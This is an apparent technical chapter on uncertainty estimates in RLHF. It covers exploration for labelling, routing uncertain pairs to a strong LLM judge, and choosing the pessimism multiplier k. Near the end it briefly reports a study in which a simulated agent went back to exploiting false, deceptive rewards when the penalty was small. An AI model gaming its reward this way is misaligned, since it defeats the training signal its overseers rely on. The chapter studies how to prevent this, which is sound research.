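In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested this with a fixed language model that wrote 100 responses to each prompt. Only the reward predictor, an ensemble of ten small networks, learned from the labels. The final system returned the response that the predictor rated highest out of 100. Picking both responses in each pair by Thompson sampling took about 3,000 comparisons to reach the performance that random picking reached after 30,000. Picking the pair with the most uncertain outcome did well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that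 this method kept refining its estimates for responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

Many of the same researchers extended the approach at Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, train the policy too, a language model with 9 billion parameters. They process prompts in batches of 64:

1. The current policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
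2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, or heads, on top of the reward model predicts the probability that a labeller would prefer one response to the other.
3. The labeller compares the pair for which these 100 predictions have the greatest variance.
4. The labels update the reward model's point estimate and then each head separately.
5. The policy trains on the point estimate alone.

The variance in the third step is about (p(1 − p)s)², the part of a label's variance that comes from missing labels. One prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative. The response pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral."

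With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The offline version collects every label from the initial policy and then trains once, so the tenfold reduction in labels reflects at least two changes. Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate versions. One retrained from scratch after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. The other updated both models after every batch, like the full method, but requested a label for a random pair of the sixteen responses. Both did much better than offline training.

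The gap between the random-pair version and the full method is the gain from exploration. The rest of the saving comes from online training, which needed a small positive constant added to every training signal to keep performance from collapsing after some number of batches. The tenfold figure therefore overstates what uncertainty estimates contribute. Liu and colleagues provide a closer estimate. Their method needed two to five times fewer comparisons than online training with random exploration, although it also trained the policy on the ensemble's own predictions.

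Choosing the most uncertain pair works well here, although it fell behind in the study by Dwaracherla and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the source of the responses. A fixed model keeps producing poor responses, and the rule keeps selecting them for labeling. A policy that improves stops producing them, so the uncertain pairs increasingly consist of good responses.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion for offline RLHF, a gain of 1,000-fold. Nobody ran either experiment. The projection comes from fitting the formula

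win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. Going from 20,000 labels matching 200,000 to a million matching a billion implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The direction of the trend is credible, but the figure of 1,000 depends heavily on two fitted exponents.

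Both studies used a large reward model to generate the labels and evaluate the final policies. The model's simulated choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward predictor also assumes. Human choices may not follow this formula, so the saving with real labellers could be much smaller.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

During training, most predicted rewards never get a human label. Pessimism lowers the uncertain ones, but a slower and more accurate judge could check them instead. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict.

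The reward model takes two responses together and predicts the difference in their rewards. This avoids the arbitrary constant that inflates σ when a model scores responses one at a time. Its uncertainty has the form √(1 + λφᵀΣφ), where φ is a list of features of the pair and Σ plays the role of H⁻¹. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 decides the comparison. Otherwise, the method uses the reward model's prediction.

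The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons in which judging by style often leads to the wrong answer. The last column shows accuracy when the same number of pairs, chosen at random, go to the judge.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
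| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer, which suggests they were harder. Routing by uncertainty still saved time. On a second benchmark, RewardBench, it reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

The effect on trained policies was much smaller. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with four responses per prompt. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the policy trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons. When about 18% of pairs went to the judge, the policy won 29.8% if those pairs were chosen by uncertainty and 28.5% if they were chosen at random. With fewer calls to the judge, random routing gave 26.5% and 27.7%, below the policy trained without a judge. Better labels should not make a policy worse, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

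Routing does not reward or penalise a response for being uncertain, because the judge's verdict replaces the reward model's uncertain prediction before the policy trains on it. It cannot help where the reward model is confidently wrong. The reward model also stays as uncertain as before unless it is trained on the verdicts, which Xu and colleagues propose as an extension. They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators.

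### Expert time and actions with real effects

Even a tenfold saving leaves a lot of work for experts. If a careful comparison takes five minutes, 20,000 of them take about 1,700 hours. The method of Asghari and colleagues also updates both models after every 64 labels, or about 310 times in total. A simulated labeller answers at once, but if specialists took a day to return each batch, collecting the labels would take ten months. Larger batches would reduce the delay but lose some of the benefit of online training.

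Informative comparisons can also be harder for people to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that selecting only the most informative queries can produce unnatural ones, such as a choice between a very bad attempt and an irrelevant one. Labellers answer confusing comparisons more randomly, so their labels contain less information than the selection rule predicted. Rules based on information gain partly avoid this because they favour questions people can answer confidently.

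The other remaining problem is that exploration can have effects outside the labelling process. Annotators can safely read a terrible answer, but an agent that sends money or a robot that handles glass may do damage before anyone can label the result. Using a separate policy for deployment does not help, because the exploring policy still has to act. Developers can let it explore in a simulator, or ask people to judge a planned action before the agent carries it out. Both methods avoid this damage, but the label then describes a simulation or a plan instead of the real outcome.

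If exploration has to happen in the real world, the reward lost to it matters again, and an exploration budget like OTO's becomes relevant. But that budget limits only the total loss. In the 20-round example, the budget would have been positive in the first round even if C's lower bound had been 0, the worst possible reward, so OTO would have tried C anyway. That is reasonable when 19 ordinary rounds can make up for one bad result. If an action could cause irreversible harm, its own lower bound has to be acceptable, regardless of the budget.

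## Choosing the confidence level

If k is too small, the correction doesn't change any choices, and if k is too large, the predicted rewards hardly matter. The useful range depends on the task and on how accurate σ is.

### What k decides in the example

Among responses A, B and C from the first section, B has the highest mean. Pessimism prefers A to B when

0.60 − 0.05k > 0.70 − 0.20k,

which is true when k is above 2/3. Optimism prefers C to B when

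0.55 + 0.45k > 0.70 + 0.20k,

which is true when k is above 0.6. In general, the threshold is the difference between the two means divided by the difference between the two values of σ. A penalty or bonus on the variance has similar thresholds, at λ = 2.7 for A over B and λ = 0.9 for C over B.

The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve. Its last column gives 2kσ for B. If the bounds hold, the pessimistic policy can do worse than B by at most this amount.

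| k | Pessimism picks | Optimism picks | Chance that a single lower bound is too high | Limit on the loss against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B | B | 31% | 0.20 |
| 1 | A | C | 16% | 0.40 |
| 2 | A | C | 2.3% | 0.80 |
| 3 | A | C | 0.1% | 1.20 |

As k increases, the guarantee gets weaker but goes from failing often to holding nearly always. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so at k = 3 the guarantee against B adds no information.

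A very large k also leads to bad choices. Suppose there is a fifth response, E, with a mean of 0.30 and a σ of 0.01, because people have labelled it hundreds of times and found it poor. Pessimism picks E once k exceeds 7.5. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the limit of increasing k the minimal uncertainty policy. It ignores reward and minimizes estimated uncertainty.

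### The width that theory prescribes

For a linear reward, Zhang and colleagues, who developed SURE, give an explicit multiplier for √(zᵀH⁻¹z). With n scalar labels, d features and a failure probability of δ, it is

k = S√ρ + s√(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + n/ρ)).

Here ρ is the ridge penalty, S is the greatest possible length of the true weight vector, and s is the standard deviation of the label noise. The first term covers the bias from ridge regression, which pulls the weights towards zero. The second covers label noise and grows with d because noise can shift the estimate in any of d directions.

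Let ρ, S and s all equal 1, so that √(zᵀH⁻¹z) is σ. With 10 features, 1,000 labels and a 5% chance of failure,

k = 1 + √(6.0 + 69.1) = 9.7.

Reducing the chance of failure to 0.1% raises k only to 10.1. The number of features affects k far more. The table compares this formula with two smaller multipliers, all for a 5% chance of failure. The smaller ones assume that the errors follow a bell curve exactly and that the labels were fixed in advance.

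| Features | Labels | Interval valid for one response | Intervals valid for all responses at once | Formula from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 31.4 |
| 2,048 | 34,000 | 2.0 | 46.4 | 147 |

Much of the increase comes from requiring all the intervals to hold at once. The rest comes from worst-case assumptions. The formula has to hold for every set of labels the learner may collect, including sets it chooses after seeing earlier labels, and for any noise with tails no heavier than a bell curve's. The proof also uses log(1 + n/ρ) where the smaller log(1 + n/(dρ)) would do. Using the smaller term would by itself reduce 9.7 to 8.2 and 147 to 78.

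If the 1,000 labels are spread evenly over the 10 features, σ is 0.10 for a response with features of length 1. The theoretical width is then 0.96, and the interval for one response has a width of 0.20. Reducing the theoretical width to 0.20 would take about 35,000 labels. In the earlier example, a k of 9.7 would select E. Developers therefore use much smaller values of k, so the proof no longer applies.

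### One response or every response

A pointwise interval contains the true reward of one response, chosen in advance, with the stated probability. Simultaneous intervals contain the true rewards of all responses at once with that probability. A policy that searches for the highest lower bound needs something closer to simultaneous intervals, because it tends to find responses whose lower bounds are above their true rewards.

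Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply a lower bound to best-of-N sampling. They fit a linear reward to comparisons from 1,500 people and also estimate how reliably each kind of person chooses the better response. Their lower bound is

estimated reward − q × standard error,

where q is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The standard error includes the extra uncertainty from estimating the labellers' reliability. The bound is asymptotic, meaning that its stated coverage is exact only in the limit of infinitely many labels.

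Their interval is pointwise, meaning that it applies to each response separately, but their proof that the selected response is good requires a confidence region that covers all responses at once. They prove that a suitable q exists and note that it depends on the number of features. With the 2,048 features in their experiment, q would have to be about 46 if the errors followed a bell curve.

In one of their examples, two models gave recipes for a cocktail, and one answer drifted into unrelated messages. The estimated rewards were 1.45 and −0.10, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.38 to 2.71. If both rewards are equally uncertain, each has a standard error of about 0.42. With q = 46, each lower bound would be about 19 below its estimate, a penalty far larger than the difference between the estimates.

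For best-of-N sampling, however, the lower bounds only have to hold for the N candidates, rather than for all possible responses, if the candidates come from a model that never trained on the reward predictor. Dividing a 5% failure probability equally among 128 candidates gives a multiplier of 3.4, whatever the number of features. With a multiplier of 1.96, about three of the 128 lower bounds would be too high on average. This shortcut fails when the policy has trained on the predictor, because the candidates then depend on the predictor's errors.

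The asymptotic approximation is another weak point. In simulations with three reward features, nominal 95% intervals covered the true reward 92–94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600 comparisons, or 200 per feature. The language model experiment had about 17 comparisons per feature.

Liu and colleagues also add the variances of two rewards as if their errors were independent, although both rewards use the same fitted weights. Errors shared by two answers cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the interval for the difference is probably too wide when the answers are similar. When Liu and colleagues used this interval to compare two language models on 805 prompts, wins exceeded losses by only six, probably because most intervals contained zero.

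The lower bound still helped slightly. The table gives the average gold reward of the selected answers.

| Candidates | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Adding the lower bound to three other selection rules improved 12 of 15 results. But the gains in the table are at most about 2%, and the lower bound did not prevent overoptimisation here. The gold reward falls by 17% between 40 and 128 candidates under both rules.

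### Setting the level with a gold reward and without one

The usual way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest gold reward. Coste and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 this way, then measured the result with the same gold reward, which slightly favours the tuned method. The best λ also depends on the KL penalty β, so developers should tune the two together. With noisy labels, the best β was 0.1 for training on the ensemble's mean and 0.01 for the pessimistic rules.

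Outside such experiments there is no gold reward. Held-out labels on old responses can test μ and σ, but they cannot directly show which k produces the best policy, because k changes which new responses the policy gives. The direct test is to train two policies with different values of k and ask people to compare their responses. If one policy wins 55% of the time, it takes about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

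Hahami and colleagues' default, λ = 1/(2β), needs no such test. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, however, it would have made λ a hundred times larger than the 0.5 they used. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for badly calibrated uncertainty, but the ensemble would have to overstate σ tenfold to explain the whole gap, so the default is probably also too pessimistic when β is small. A developer who uses it should at least compare the size of the penalties with the differences in predicted reward.

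The level can also change with the number of rounds left. Suppose C is equally likely to be worth 0.10 or 1.00, which gives the same μ and σ as before. B is worth exactly 0.70, and one label reveals C's reward. Trying C costs 0.15 on average in the current round. Half the time C turns out to be better than B by 0.30, so the label gains 0.15 on average in every later round. With T rounds left, including the current one, the bonus for C should be

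0.15(T − 1), or k = (T − 1)/3.

Trying C increases total reward when three or more rounds remain, makes no difference when two remain, and reduces it in the last round. This is why RUNE lowers its bonus during training and why OTO's exploration budget depends on how many rounds remain. But the calculation never makes k negative, so pessimism in the last round needs a separate reason, such as that maximisation tends to select overestimates or that bad responses are especially harmful.

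### How much the exact value matters

Published results differ on how carefully λ needs tuning. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked well with both clean and noisy labels, and concluded that tuning may be unnecessary. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a narrower range in a simulated task with trap states and deceptive rewards. Below λ = 2, the agent sometimes went back to exploiting false rewards. At λ = 5 it avoided them, and above 10 it explored less and earned lower returns.

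Values of λ are not comparable, because they depend on the scale of the rewards. Results should also stay flat over any range of λ where no choice is near its threshold. With only A, B and C, for example, every λ above 2.7 gives the same pessimistic choice. A task with many closely matched options has many thresholds, so small changes in λ alter more choices.

Some studies only compare a penalty with no penalty. Zhai and colleagues found that adding their penalty lowered the predicted reward and raised the gold reward. This shows that the penalty helped, but not whether a smaller or larger coefficient would have been better. Among the methods that explore, SELM was sensitive to the size of its bonus, while OTO's results hardly depended on α.

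Ensemble size seems to matter little beyond a certain point. Using ensembles of complete reward models, Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable improvement from three members to four, but usually not from four to five. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) varied the number of small reward heads on a shared model and used them to choose among 16 answers to questions about images. Average accuracy was 56.1% with 10 heads, 56.5% with 20, 56.4% with 50 and 56.6% with 100.

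### Calibration comes first

The 71% error in a small ensemble's variance comes from the formula √(2/(K − 1)), which applies to K independent members whose predictions follow a bell curve. The error is 47% for 10 members and 14% for 100, and reducing it to 10% takes 201 members.

With five members and a true σ of 0.20, the estimated σ falls between 0.07 and 0.33 about 95% of the time. If B's estimate varies over this range while A's σ is exact, the threshold for choosing A over B can be anywhere from k = 0.35 to k = 5, so fine-tuning k between 1 and 1.5 makes little sense.

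Pessimism also selects for responses whose σ is underestimated. Among 100 responses with the same true σ, the smallest estimate from a five-member ensemble is typically about a quarter of the true value. A rule that favours small σ tends to choose that response, just as a greedy rule tends to choose responses with overestimated means. Training does not average out the error, because the ensemble is fixed and gives the same text the same wrong σ every time.

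Adding members reduces this noise but not the errors that all members share. This may be why accuracy barely changed when the number of heads rose from 10 to 100, even though the sampling error in the variance fell by a factor of more than three.

Doubling k has the same effect as doubling every σ, so tuning k can correct a σ that is too small by the same factor everywhere, but not one that is too small only for some responses. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that both extremes are unsafe in the second case. A small k lets the policy exploit overestimated rewards, and a large k sends it to the responses whose uncertainty is underestimated.

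Their alternative limits how far the policy may move from the one that collected the data. It multiplies the size of each action's change in probability by that action's uncertainty, and the sum over actions may not exceed a limit ε. Moving 10% of the probability from an action with an uncertainty of 0.05 to one with 0.45 adds 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.05 to this sum. At ε = 0 the policy copies the old one, however bad the uncertainty estimates are. With the same uncertainty estimates, this method outperformed an uncertainty penalty on two simple control tasks and on Atari games. A KL penalty gives RLHF a similar fallback, because a large β keeps the policy close to the reference policy. This is a good reason to keep some KL penalty when σ is uncertain.

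When the labels are scores, developers can check calibration by dividing the squared prediction error for each held-out label by σ² plus the noise variance. The average should be about 1, and a higher average means σ is too small. When the labels are comparisons, developers can check whether responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. Hahami and colleagues also recommend recording how confident labellers are, because ordinary training treats 51% and 99% preferences as the same label.

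A calibration check on old data can still mislead, because σ may become less informative as the policy changes, as it did for the ordinary LoRA ensemble of Zhai and colleagues. The check should therefore include labeled responses from the latest policy.

### A procedure for choosing k

No experiment has tested the following steps together, and the numbers are only starting points.

1. Ask people to label a few hundred responses from the current policy and use them to check σ. If σ is wrong by a constant factor, rescale it. If large errors are no more common where σ is large, set k to 0 and limit the policy with β instead.
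2. Count the training runs that will still follow new labels. If there are any, use uncertainty to decide what people label, with a bonus that shrinks as the last run approaches. Choose k separately for the policy that users will see.
3. Set the pessimistic k for that policy by the cost of an error. If a bad response costs about as much as a missed good one, start at 1 or below. If the new policy must not be worse than the old one, measure rewards relative to the old policy and start at 2, or at about 3.4 for best-of-128 sampling from a model that never trained on the predictor. If a single error could be irreversible, require an acceptable lower bound for each action, and keep the old behaviour where the bound is too low.
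4. On a sample of prompts, calculate the thresholds at which the preferred response changes. If the chosen k changes almost no choices, the penalty has little effect. If it nearly always selects the response with the smallest σ, it is too large.
5. Compare two values of k with human judgements only if the label budget allows it. With 20,000 labels, 780 comparisons are about 4% of the budget. With 1,000 labels, keep the starting value and use the labels to improve the predictor.
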